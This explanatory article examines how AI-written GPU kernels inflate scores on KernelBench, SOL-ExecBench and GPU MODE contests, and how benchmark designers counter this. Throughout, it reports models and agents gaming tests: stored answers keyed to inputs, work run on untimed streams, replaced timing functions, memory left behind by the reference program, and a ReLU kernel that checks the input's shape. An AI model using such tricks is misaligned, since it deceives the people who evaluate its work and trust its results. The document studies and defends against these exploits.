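The researchers switched on TF32 in the baseline and added hidden correctness tests with rescaled and negated inputs. The average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than ordinary PyTorch code. No model averaged above 1 at any of the three difficulty levels.

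Most of that fall came from the baseline. The clearest evidence is Level 2, where each problem chains several operations, often including a large matrix multiplication:

| GPT-5.5 at Level 2 | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| FP32 baseline, standard tests | 1.67 |
| TF32 baseline, standard tests | 0.88 |
| TF32 baseline, hidden tests | 0.85 |

At Level 1, where each problem is a single operation, the hidden tests mattered more. They lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions (the sliding-window sums common in image models), and many Level 1 problems contain neither.

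The fall from 1.67 to 0.88 measures how much the choice of baseline matters, but not how much of the gain came from switching on TF32 or how many submissions used it. A faster baseline lowers every kernel's ratio, including that of a kernel that computed in full FP32 and beat the old baseline through good engineering.

The old baseline wasn't FP32 throughout either, because PyTorch's current defaults turn TF32 off for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions. This may be why the new baseline made relatively little difference at Level 3, which consists of whole neural networks, many of them convolutional. At least one model's speed-up fell by half or more on 37 of 100 problems at Level 2, but on only 6 of 50 at Level 3.

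PyTorch has changed its default for matrix multiplications. An older edition of its *Numerical accuracy* lists TF32 as on by default for both matrix multiplications and convolutions. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32* proposed making users opt in, because some users' results had lost accuracy, and PyTorch switched TF32 off for matrix multiplications from version 1.12. The change also gave submissions to this benchmark, which was created later, an easy way to score well by switching TF32 back on. They would have gained nothing from doing so under the earlier default.

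### The same comparison in BF16

The researchers checked their explanation by converting the reference model and its inputs to BF16 and telling the models to optimise for that format. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 without any special setting, so the baseline already used them and a submission could not gain speed just by switching them on. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3, but only 0.90 at Level 1.

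The paper attributes these gains to fusion. Ordinary PyTorch code runs operations one at a time, and each writes its result to memory for the next to read. A fused kernel does several operations in one pass and skips the memory reads and writes between them. In BF16 the multiplication takes about half as long, so those reads and writes take up a larger share of the total time and removing them helps more. On 21 Level 2 problems, the speed-up was below 1 in the TF32 comparison and above 1 in BF16.

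One of these problems multiplies a matrix and then applies four smaller operations. GPT-5.5's fused kernel scored 0.21 against the TF32 baseline, while its BF16 kernel scored 1.70. The paper estimates that in BF16 the multiplication takes 0.4 milliseconds and the other operations 0.15. If fusion removed all of that 0.15, the speed-up would be 0.55 / 0.4, or about 1.4, which is still less than 1.70. A saving of that size also cannot explain why the fused kernel took almost five times as long as its baseline. The two programs, which GPT-5.5 wrote in response to different prompts, must have differed in something besides fusion.

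The averages also cover different sets of problems, because only correct kernels count towards them and GPT-5.5 solved 99% of Level 2 correctly in the TF32 comparison but 84.5% in BF16. The BF16 result is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 can beat PyTorch when both work at the same precision, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the advantage.

### A stricter tolerance and a higher average

Because of the same averaging rule, GPT-5.5's average speed-up at Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25 when the researchers tightened the FP32 tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001. This is the oddest result in the paper, since a stricter correctness check ought to make a model look worse.

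No kernel became faster. For any one problem, a stricter check can only remove candidates, so the fastest correct kernel stays the same or gives way to a slower one. The average rose because GPT-5.5 now had a correct kernel for only 83 of the 100 problems, down from 99, and the 16 that dropped out had been slow. The reported figures even show how slow. If *g* is the geometric mean of those 16, and the other 83 averaged at least 1.25 before the change, then

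0.90^99 ≥ 1.25^83 × g^16

so *g* is at most about 0.16. On average, the excluded kernels had taken at least six times as long as the baseline.

According to the paper, the excluded problems mostly involve large sums, such as softmax and layer normalisation (which rescales numbers by their average and spread). In these problems, adding the numbers in a different but legitimate order can change the results by close to 0.0001. The stricter check was therefore mostly not catching kernels that used lower precision to gain speed, because such kernels would have been fast. Other models show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, went from 0.46 to 0.85 as its share of correct kernels fell from 95% to 71%.

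The paper's statement that no model beats PyTorch on average thus depends on a tolerance of 0.001. At 0.0001, a reader who looked only at the speed column would conclude that GPT-5.5 beats PyTorch by a quarter on single operations. Under two other scoring rules, a stricter check can lower the average but not raise it. METR used the reference code whenever an agent produced nothing faster, so a failed problem counted as 1, and Lin and colleagues count it as zero.

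### Whether a TF32 speed-up is legitimate

*KernelBench* allows any technique that makes good use of the hardware, such as using Tensor Cores, which supports accepting lower precision. A Stanford team that generated fast kernels for the benchmark in 2025 accepted lower precision within a tolerance of 0.01, according to the website 4o4 AI. The Decoder, reporting on the same kernels, listed the switch from FP32 to FP16, another 16-bit format, among established techniques. PyTorch recommends TF32 for networks that do not need full precision, and notes that most networks train equally well with it.

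The task can also be read as a request for FP32. KernelBench prescribes the precision of the inputs along with their shape, and a version of KernelBench for the UK government's testing software has a "computation precision" setting that defaults to FP32. Some users need the extra digits. MONAI mentions traditional computer graphics as a field where TF32 may cause problems. Turing, a company with its own kernel benchmark, does not allow speed-ups from reduced precision.

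Lin and colleagues list "precision downgrade", which means computing in a lower precision and converting the result back, as the most common exploit in their benchmark, with 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. METR's comparison programs did essentially the same thing. Yet Lin and colleagues permit it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems do not need all 32 bits. Judging kernels by their results is sensible, but they reject submissions partly on the verdict of an LLM judge that reads the code without running it. The judge can see the conversion in the code but may be unable to tell how large the error will be, so the count of 259 could include kernels that were accurate enough.

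Another objection is that the score is supposed to measure skill in writing kernels. Switching on TF32 takes one line and requires no kernel, so the gain shows only knowledge of PyTorch's settings. Somebody who only wants a slow model to run faster would not object, since one line that doubles the speed is easier to maintain than several hundred lines of custom code that do the same.

For ordinary neural networks, the speed-up should count as legitimate but earn no credit for kernel writing. Putting TF32 into the baseline removes that credit without labelling any submission as cheating. The researchers concede that their correction penalises models that sensibly use NVIDIA's own library for matrix multiplications. They accept that penalty as realistic, which seems fair because the user could have had the same speed without the model.

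A kernel that kept to FP32 scores lower against the new baseline. In the earlier example, PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds in FP32 and 4 in TF32. If an agent writes a true FP32 kernel that takes 6, it has beaten PyTorch at the precision named in the task, and its score against the old baseline is 1.33. Against the new one, its score is 0.67, lower than that of a submission that only changed the precision setting. A benchmark could avoid this by stating the required precision in the task and timing each submission against a baseline of the same precision.

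## Reusing work between timed runs

A kernel can also score well without computing anything faster if part of the work happens before the timer starts. Scoring code runs each submission many times because a single measurement is noisy, and the program can reuse anything it keeps from an earlier run. Engineers expect some of this reuse and reject some as cheating. Whether the rest is legitimate depends on how people will call the program.

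### What a program can keep

The timing loop in SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA benchmark by Lin and colleagues, is typical. After checking the submission's answers, the scoring code calls the submission ten times as an untimed warm-up, then 50 times with the timer running. It does this three times and averages the results. Each call gets a fresh copy of the input, but the numbers are the same.

The warm-up exists because first calls don't reflect typical speed. Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* gives an example in which the first call to a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the next took 22.4. Loading NVIDIA's library accounted for most of the difference. An average over ten calls that included the first would be about 298 microseconds, most of it loading time.

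Several other things can survive from one call to the next, listed here from accepted practice to plain exploit:

| What the program keeps | What makes it useless | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled code and loaded libraries | A different program or graphics card | Accepted |
| Tuning choices, such as how to divide the work among threads | A different input size | Accepted |
| Weights rearranged into a faster layout | Any change to the weights | Accepted if the weights stay fixed in use |
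| Input data still in the card's cache | Other data displacing it | No fault of the program, but scoring code often clears the cache |
| Finished answers | Any change to the input | Exploit, unless users repeat their inputs |
| The reference program's answer, left in an old output buffer | Anything overwriting that memory | Exploit |

The table orders items by how much of the user's situation must stay the same for them to be worth keeping, from least to most. Compiled code works for any input, while a finished answer is useless once any number in the input changes. In a loop that repeats the same inputs, both look equally useful.

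The cache is a small, fast memory on the card, and a kernel cannot control what it holds at the start. Lin and colleagues overwrite 256 megabytes before every timed run so that the input has to come from main memory. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a language model to write kernels, instead ran the reference and the submission in random order so that neither would benefit from the cache more often. Overwriting the cache is more realistic unless, in actual use, the kernel's input will have come straight from another kernel.

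### When a setup cost pays off

Suppose a program needs 50 milliseconds of setup, after which each call takes 1 millisecond. The baseline needs no setup and takes 3 milliseconds per call. If the setup happens during the warm-up, the score is 3. A user who makes *n* calls gets

speed-up = 3*n* / (50 + *n*)

| Calls | Baseline | Program with setup | Speed-up for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ms | 51 ms | 0.06 |
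| 25 | 75 ms | 75 ms | 1 |
| 100 | 300 ms | 150 ms | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,050 ms | 2.86 |

The user saves time only after 25 calls. A company that loads a model once and serves a million requests gets almost the full threefold speedup, while somebody who processes ten images and closes the program waits twice as long as before.

How long the setup stays valid matters as well as the number of calls. A setup that rearranges a network's weights stays valid until the weights change. They never change in a finished model, but during training they change after every step, so the program would have to repeat the setup each time and would take 51 milliseconds per call, 17 times as long as the baseline. The timing loop keeps the weights fixed, so the score is 3 in both cases. The gain is legitimate if the task describes a finished model that will run many times. If the task doesn't say how the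 program will be used, the gain is disputed, which the task's author could have resolved by stating the intended use in one sentence.

Even a standard measurement leaves out some of the time users spend waiting. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* records a series of kernel launches and replays it, which removes most of the time the main processor spends starting each one. This treats all submissions alike, but a user who makes one kernel call at a time still has to wait for each launch. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead judges each kernel inside the complete software framework that would use it.

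### Contest entries that shared work between calls

Programming contests have produced cases all along this scale. *Optimizing an NVFP4 Group GEMM Kernel on Blackwell*, by jkzhang7, describes a program that multiplies groups of matrices and needs small tables describing them. The program saved these tables and reused them when it detected the same matrices. The GPU still did every multiplication, so the reuse saves time for someone who calls the program repeatedly on the same matrices, but almost no time for anyone else.

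GPU MODE (2026), a community that runs kernel contests, reported that an agent's entry for the same type of problem went further. The scoring code timed 15 calls and divided the total by 15, and the entry pooled all 15 into a single launch. On the smallest problem, a single call took 18.75 microseconds and the pooled launch took 72.51. The reported time per call was therefore 4.83 microseconds, which made the kernel seem 3.88 times as fast as it was.

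The card did all 15 calculations, although GPU MODE calls the speed-up fake. By GPU MODE's measurements, a launch takes about 19.5 microseconds to start up even if it has almost nothing to compute, and the pooled launch started up once instead of 15 times. Someone with 15 such problems waiting would finish them almost four times sooner. But a program that receives them one at a time cannot pool them, and the contest was about the time for one. On the largest problem, pooling would have improved efficiency by only 8%, and the entry switched it off there. The switch shows that the agent had worked out when pooling was worthwhile, though an engineer writing an honest batch program would add the same switch.

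*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* gives the clearest case of stored answers. In it, an AI agent called Twinkle describes its own entry in a 2026 GPU MODE contest. Entrants had to find the eigenvectors of large batches of matrices, the directions that a matrix only stretches. Twinkle's best honest program averaged 29.9 milliseconds over 13 workloads. It reused its connection to NVIDIA's solver and its working memory from call to call, which Twinkle considers ordinary practice. Another version, which used stored answers, averaged 1.2 milliseconds and took first place, ahead of an entry that averaged 7.1.

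That version computed a fingerprint from the shape of the input and 256 of its numbers, then looked the fingerprint up in a table of answers. The scoring code had already called the program on the same matrices to check its answers, so the table already held those answers when the timer started. The scoring code cleared the card's cache between runs but not the program's table. It also checked the answers after the timed runs, and they were correct.

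Twinkle writes that whether this was cheating "depends on the contract." A service whose clients repeatedly ask about the same matrix should store the answer, and 1.2 milliseconds would be an accurate time for a repeated request. But the other contestants were computing eigenvectors inside the timed call, so ranking a lookup against them made no sense. The program would also have been unsafe in a real service, because it gives the same answer for two different matrices that match in the 256 sampled places. By 13 July the entry had disappeared from the ranking, and the remaining entry from Twinkle's user was 27th at 40 milliseconds.

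Twinkle proposes that every timed call use a matrix the program has never seen. A program could then save time by reusing compiled code and working memory but not stored answers, so no one would have to judge motives to separate legitimate reuse from exploitation. For neural networks, the rule would still have to specify whether the weights count as part of the input.

### Sakana's memory exploit and CUDA-L1's cached results

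In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary code search that turned PyTorch programs into kernels. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not reproduce them. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

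In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the company later measured how much such weaknesses can affect results. They ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding whole tasks also removes any honest kernels written for them, so the drop is not an exact measure of cheating.

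The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists a memory exploit that uses an empty kernel among the common exploits on KernelBench. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how an exploit of this type works. The scoring code runs the reference program first, then releases the memory that held its output. The submission allocates memory for its own output without filling it, and may receive the block just released, which still contains the right answer. More random test inputs would not help, because the reference program computes a new right answer before each one. Keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over prevents the exploit without affecting legitimate kernels, which don't rely on data left in memory they haven't written to.

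Some of the benchmark's own recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, carried their internal state from one call into the next. The Stanford lab rewrote them to take that state as an explicit input and return it as an output. Before that fix, a reader could hardly have called a submission an exploit for keeping state in the same way.

CUDA-L1's model learned to write programs that store each answer under the memory address of its input. When a new input had the same address as an old one, the program returned the old answer. This should have failed the correctness check, but in a few cases the old answer was within the tolerance of the new one. Unlike Twinkle's lookup, this method would be useless even to a client who repeats requests, because an address identifies a place in memory, not the numbers stored there.

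The researchers added a line to the prompt forbidding the agent to "cache or reuse previous results" and requiring the code to "execute fully on each run". Taken literally, the second requirement would also forbid the setup in the example above, so an agent that obeyed it strictly would give up speed that most users would want.

Work that ran outside the timer was a bigger problem than caching. A graphics card can process several queues of work, called streams, and KernelBench's timer covered only the main one. In the first version of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 kernels put work on other streams, which raised the overall speed-up to 18 times. Other kernels returned an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it. After repairs, the system's average speed-up was 3.12 times and its median was 1.42 times.

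Two other precautions in *CUDA-L1* show how hard it is to act on a high score alone. The researchers re-measured any speed-up above 3 on a second card and accepted it if the results were within 10% of each other. This catches faulty measurements but not stored answers, which are just as fast on the second card. They also capped the training reward for unusually fast kernels, which limits how much the model learns from an unnoticed exploit but also how much it learns from a real discovery.

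### What SOL-ExecBench and KernelGuard rejected

Lin and colleagues found the same tricks when they let agents loose on SOL-ExecBench. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Apart from lower precision, the most common grounds were these:

| Exploit | Submissions | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | Check that the functions are still at their original memory addresses |
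| Running work on a stream the timer does not cover | 100 | Ban extra streams |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | Shift the input's address by 256 bytes before every run, and have an LLM judge read the code |

In one of their cases, an agent turned a legitimate technique into an exploit. A program can record a series of launches and replay it, as AMD's own timing method does. The agent ran the calculation during the recording, but on a stream that the recording did not capture. The output buffer therefore held the right answer when the correctness check ran, while the replays that the scoring code timed contained no work.

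The shifted addresses defeat a program that stores answers by address, as CUDA-L1's did. They would not stop Twinkle's, which identified inputs by their numbers, because each copy of the input contains the same numbers. Lin and colleagues rely on the LLM judge to catch that kind of program. The ban on extra streams is cruder because it also blocks a normal way to gain speed, which is to run work on several streams at once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may prevent submissions from matching some of the baselines, but accept this because kernels for large language models usually gain little from extra streams.

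*CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, lists its prohibitions in the benchmark specification, so entrants can check what is banned before they submit. The specification bars stored outputs and calls to existing library kernels, but expressly permits low-level building blocks inside a submission.

Live contests have far more programs to check. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a filter installed during three AMD contests open to people and coding agents. It combines fixed rules written by experts, a check for physically impossible speeds, and an LLM judge. When the judge flags a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule, which takes less compute to run and which people can inspect.

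Before the filter, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. Entrants may have stopped cheating because it no longer helped them, or they may have switched to exploits that the filter misses. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which. Like other counts of exploits, these rates also leave out the honest programs that the filter rejected.

### The hardware speed limit

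A physically impossible speed is strong evidence that a program skipped work, because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the rules. A card can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes, so

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculated the minimum time for multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices in BF16 on NVIDIA's H100. The product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations, which need at least 0.138 milliseconds at the card's peak of 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 megabytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. A kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds has therefore done something other than the stated calculation. The lab adds that a kernel right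 at the limit also deserves a closer look, since the estimate assumes perfect use of the card.

The limit changes with the precision, because the H100's peak does. With NVIDIA's published rates for the other formats, the same product has these limits:

| Arithmetic | Peak operations per second | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 trillion | 2.05 ms |
| TF32 | 495 trillion | 0.28 ms |
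| BF16 | 990 trillion | 0.138 ms |

Suppose a submission for an FP32 task reports 0.5 milliseconds. Under the first limit, it must have skipped three quarters of the work, but under the second it may have done all of it in TF32, so a reviewer would need to check whether the task allowed TF32. NVIDIA's newer solver library, which Twinkle used, can also imitate each FP32 multiplication with nine BF16 ones. At the H100's rates, nine BF16 products would take at least 1.25 milliseconds, so a kernel could run well under the ordinary FP32 limit and still deliver close to FP32 accuracy. Someone who wants to avoid false accusations should base the limit on the fastest format on the card, although this will miss some programs that did skip work.

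Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel whose apparent speed no choice of number format can explain. An agent at Wafer, a company that automates kernel writing, produced a program for AMD's MI300X card that was apparently 104 times as fast as PyTorch. It supposedly multiplied by a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix of FP32 numbers in 0.020 milliseconds. The matrix takes up about 1.07 gigabytes, so just reading it at the card's 5.3 terabytes per second takes 0.2 milliseconds, ten times as long. AMD gives the card's FP32 peak as about 163 trillion operations per second. The kernel's supposed speed was about 10 times that peak on Wafer's count of operations, or 20 times if additions and multiplications count separately, not roughly 1,000 times as Wafer estimated.

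The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the card provides. The driver didn't reject the request, and the output was garbage, but the correct answers were so small that it still fell within the tolerance. Wafer treats this as reward hacking, though it looks like an arithmetic slip by the agent. The company now also applies Google Cloud's rule of thumb that repeated runs must give identical output. This check catches the kernel, but it would also reject a legitimate one whose threads add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

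Speed limits miss many exploits. The largest batch in Twinkle's contest contained 640 matrices of 512 by 512 numbers, and reading them and writing the eigenvectors takes about 0.17 milliseconds on the contest's B200 card. A lookup that takes around 1.2 milliseconds would pass a limit based on that time. A limit based on operations would be stricter, but someone would first have to establish the minimum number of operations an eigenvector method needs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the limit both as a hard check and as a description of the required work for an LLM judge. Without this filtering, the paper's reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

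SOL-ExecBench builds the limit into the score itself. With *L* for the limit, *B* for the baseline's time and *T* for the submission's,

score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a submission that also takes 100 scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A reported time of 25 would score 2, above the maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues review both the kernel and the limit after such a result, because the limit can be wrong. The figure of 2 × 4096³ is based on the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices, which needs eight block multiplications where one round of Strassen's method, known since 1969, needs seven. Using Strassen's method would lower the H100's limit to about 0.121 milliseconds. Their software also calculates the limit from the sizes of the inputs alone, so a kernel that makes use of repeated or structured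 values may legitimately beat it.

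## An audit of 453 fast GPU programs

A kernel can also save time by relying on facts about its input, such as the size of a matrix or the range of its values. Engineers often specialise programs this way, but a fact that holds in the tests may not hold in real use. In the appendices of *KernelBench-Verified*, the study that re-timed seven models against a TF32 baseline, researchers decide kernel by kernel which facts a program may rely on.

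### A ReLU kernel that returned its input

ReLU, a basic operation in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. The benchmark's test input for it was a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had exactly those dimensions and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel scored a speed-up of 374, the highest in the benchmark.

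The hardware limit alone would have shown that the 374-fold speedup wasn't real. The table is 6.4 gigabytes, and an H200 card, with a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read it and write the result. For a working kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have had to take a second. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab timed the benchmark's ReLU task at about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100.

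For any other dimensions, the kernel ran a proper ReLU. The paper takes this as a sign of deliberate exploitation, because the fallback would satisfy a checker that tried other sizes. A stronger sign is that the kernel decided whether to skip ReLU by checking only the dimensions. Skipping ReLU is valid when no number is negative, and only the benchmark's own test connects those dimensions with positive numbers.

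### Four versions of every input

To catch such programs, the researchers multiplied each test input by four constants:

| Multiplier | What it should catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary mistakes |
| 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| 0.01 | Trouble near zero, such as division by a tiny variance |
| −1 | Programs that assume positive inputs |

A kernel had to be right on all four inputs, though the researchers timed it only on the original. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the ordinary test but failed a hidden one. Twenty-six of these problems were single operations. Negating the input exposed the most failures. The correct ReLU of the negated table is all zeros, but GPT-5.5's kernel returned the negative numbers.

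Some of the failures were honest mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which takes one pass over the data instead of two. The formula is mathematically correct but can lose all its significant digits in FP32. For the numbers 9,999 and 10,001, it subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,001. FP32 stores both as 100,000,000, so the variance is computed as 0 instead of 1. The kernel passed the ordinary test but was off by up to 0.236 on the tripled input.

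The paper's introduction attributes 11.6% of problems to exploits of the test values. That figure counts every problem that the hidden tests affected but the new baseline did not, including any where the kernel failed because of rounding. The appendix describes the failures at 3 and 0.01 as correctness errors, not intentional shortcuts.

The tests also have a gap. If the original numbers all lie between 0 and 1, each of the four versions contains only positive or only negative numbers. A ReLU kernel could then pass all four by checking only the first number and returning the input if it is positive or zeros if it is negative. No model had a reason to write this, because the models never saw the hidden tests, but the paper concedes that a model might anticipate fixed multipliers. The Stanford lab's optional input generator includes random numbers between −1 and 1, and this kernel would fail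 on those.

### Facts about size and facts about values

The researchers changed the values but kept the dimensions the same, because fast kernels depend on knowing the dimensions in advance. Their example is a problem that chains six operations over 64 channels (a channel is one layer of an image's data). GPT-5.5's kernel has the number 64 written into its loop over the channels, so the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate results in registers, the fastest memory on the card. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With a variable number of channels, the compiler could do neither, and much of the gain would disappear.

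A test with other dimensions would have misclassified both kernels. The ReLU exploit would have passed because of its fallback, and the 64-channel kernel would have failed on a network with 128 channels because it ignores every channel after the 64th.

The demonstration for *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* presents the opposing argument that a check with one shape, one number format and one random seed misses whole classes of bugs. The 64-channel kernel does have a defect that a user could run into, since it returns a wrong answer for larger networks without warning. A benchmark could test other dimensions and accept either a correct answer or an error message, which would allow specialised kernels while rejecting silent failures.

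A kernel may rely on a fact about its input values if the task states that fact, so the paper's view that relying on the test values has no legitimate justification is too strict as a general rule. For example, a kernel may skip the empty half of a matrix that the task describes as triangular, and the paper's own hidden tests leave zeros in place so that such matrices stay triangular. The ReLU task, however, did not state that its inputs would be positive. The dimensions of a problem are usually part of the task statement, so a kernel may usually rely on them.

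### Problems whose answer is always zero

Algebra can make a program much faster without any assumption about the test. One KernelBench problem multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix. Both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so the reference program performs about 137 billion operations, nearly all on zeros. Few people would object to the faster program that the model in *CUDA-L1* wrote. It multiplies each row of the full matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which takes about 17 million multiplications, and it ran 64 times as fast as the reference.

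In three other problems, algebra leaves no calculation at all. GPT-5.5 noticed this each time and returned zeros:

| Problem | Why the answer is zero | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | It shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, then averages everything | 71 |
| 80 | It reduces each row to its largest number, then subtracts the row's average, which is that same number | 34 |
| 83 | It replaces positive numbers with zero, then replaces negative numbers with zero | 235 |

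The hidden tests cannot catch these programs, because zero is the correct answer for every version of the input. The speed-ups are also a poor measure of the kernels. Dividing PyTorch's times by the speed-ups gives kernel times of 22, 11 and 18 microseconds, so the 34-fold and 235-fold speed-ups differ mainly because PyTorch took 0.386 milliseconds on one problem and 4.27 milliseconds on the other.

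The researchers removed all three problems. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98, and the finding that no model beats PyTorch would have held only narrowly.

The researchers kept Problems 18, 42 and 44, where algebra also gave speed-ups of more than 10 times, because the answers still depend on the input. Problem 44 averages the output of a transposed convolution, which multiplies each input number by every number in a filter and adds the results at neighbouring positions. With inputs 1 and 2 and a filter of 3 and 4, the output is 3, 10 and 8. These add up to 21, which is also the sum of the inputs times the sum of the filter (3 × 7), so a program that needs only the average can skip the convolution.

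That makes a workable rule for a benchmark, but returning zeros and multiplying two sums take the same kind of insight. *CUDA-L1* treats the zero as a discovery. Its system reached a 120-fold speed-up on Problem 83, and the paper praises it for finding "mathematical invariants that humans might overlook". The program took the shortcut only after checking that the lower limit in the second step was zero, so it assumed nothing it had not verified. The shortcut alone gave a 29-fold speed-up. The rest came from additions such as preparing the zeros before the timer started, which is another case of reusing work between runs.

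*CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a rival system, objects that this top-ranked program contains no CUDA kernel, and that the same is true of nine of *CUDA-L1*'s ten best results. The objection is fair if the score is supposed to measure kernel writing. Without problems 80 and 83, *CUDA-L1*'s average at Level 2 would fall from 3.55 to about 2.1.

Spotting the zero was a real discovery about the problem. Someone whose network contained such a block would gain little from a faster version, but would want to know that the block does nothing and that the network probably has a bug. *KernelBench-Verified* therefore blames the benchmark's specification rather than the models, and the problems can be removed without calling anyone's program an exploit.

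Problem 23 is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The paper says that all three answers are zero whatever the weights, but in a trained network the answer to Problem 23 can depend on the input. Group normalisation makes each group average zero, then multiplies every channel by a scale and adds a shift, both of which are weights that training adjusts. The answer is zero in an untrained network because the scales are 1 and the shifts are 0. Suppose a group has two channels with the normalised values 1 and −1. With scales of 2 and 1 and shifts of 0, they become 2 and −1, which average 0.5. If the input had produced −1 and 1 instead, the average would be −0.5.

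Sakana AI's kernel leaderboard, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, has a version of Problem 23 that adds 0.02 to every shift. The kernel shown there averages the shifts, ignores the input and the scales, and runs 112 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output is correct only when the scales within each group are equal. The log of another automated search, *2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean*, includes the model's note that its answer of zero assumes the default shift.

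The researchers' check for constant answers could not have detected this dependence. It ran every reference program with three random seeds on all four versions of the input, but the scales and shifts start at 1 and 0 regardless of the seed. By the paper's standard, a program that returns zeros on Problem 23 relies on values that happen to hold in the test, though every submission had to match the same untrained network.

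### The tasks METR removed

People had argued over such problems before. When METR adapted KernelBench in 2025, it removed tasks whose answers hardly changed from one random input to the next, because a program could store the answer. It also removed tasks with nearly uniform outputs, because those tasks are unrealistically easy to speed up. One of them took the average of a softmax's *n* outputs, which is always 1/*n* because the outputs add up to 1. METR reported removing 45 tasks, while the Stanford lab whose members created KernelBench puts the number at 43.

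The lab agreed with much of the criticism but not with removing so many tasks. It replaced only the tasks it could not find a way to repair. It also kept some of the redundant operations and drastic reductions that METR had flagged, if they occur in real programs, such as classifiers, or reveal interesting edge cases. METR wanted to be able to tell from every output whether the program had done the work. The lab also wanted the tasks to resemble real code, which contains redundant steps that a good engineer would remove. METR had written that better inputs or starting weights could repair many of the tasks it removed, so the two positions were closer than they might seem from the number of removals.

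After its repairs, the lab expected every Level 2 task to have an output that varies with the input, but it apparently missed the three zero problems. *KernelBench-Verified* does not state which version it used, but its ReLU input is far too large for the original task, which took 0.013 milliseconds.

### What the two judges flagged

After the researchers applied the hidden tests and the TF32 baseline and removed the zero problems, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. They gave each kernel to two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, along with the reference program and the measured speed and memory use. Each judge could call the kernel legitimate, a hack or uncertain.

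| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Claude flagged 14 kernels and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, with six flagged by both. Random picks would have overlapped on about one, so the judges agreed more than chance would predict, but on only six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged. Both judges were also contestants. Three of the joint flags fell on GPT-5.5's kernels and one on Claude Sonnet's, so neither judge simply avoided flagging its own work.

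The researchers then reviewed the six by hand:

| Task and model | What the kernel does | Speed-up | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, Kimi K2.6 | Matches labels with rows instead of columns | 8.3 | Hack |
| Cumulative product, GPT-5.5 | Stops once the product is zero | 4.3 | Hack |
| Six-operation chain, GPT-5.5 | Fixes a loop at 64 channels | 2.2 | Legitimate |
| Vision transformer, GPT-5.5 | Fixes loops at 128 steps | 1.7 | Legitimate |
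| NetVLAD, Gemini 3 Flash | Divides by a formula instead of a measured length | 1.1 | Hack |
| LSTM, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | 1.02 | Hack |

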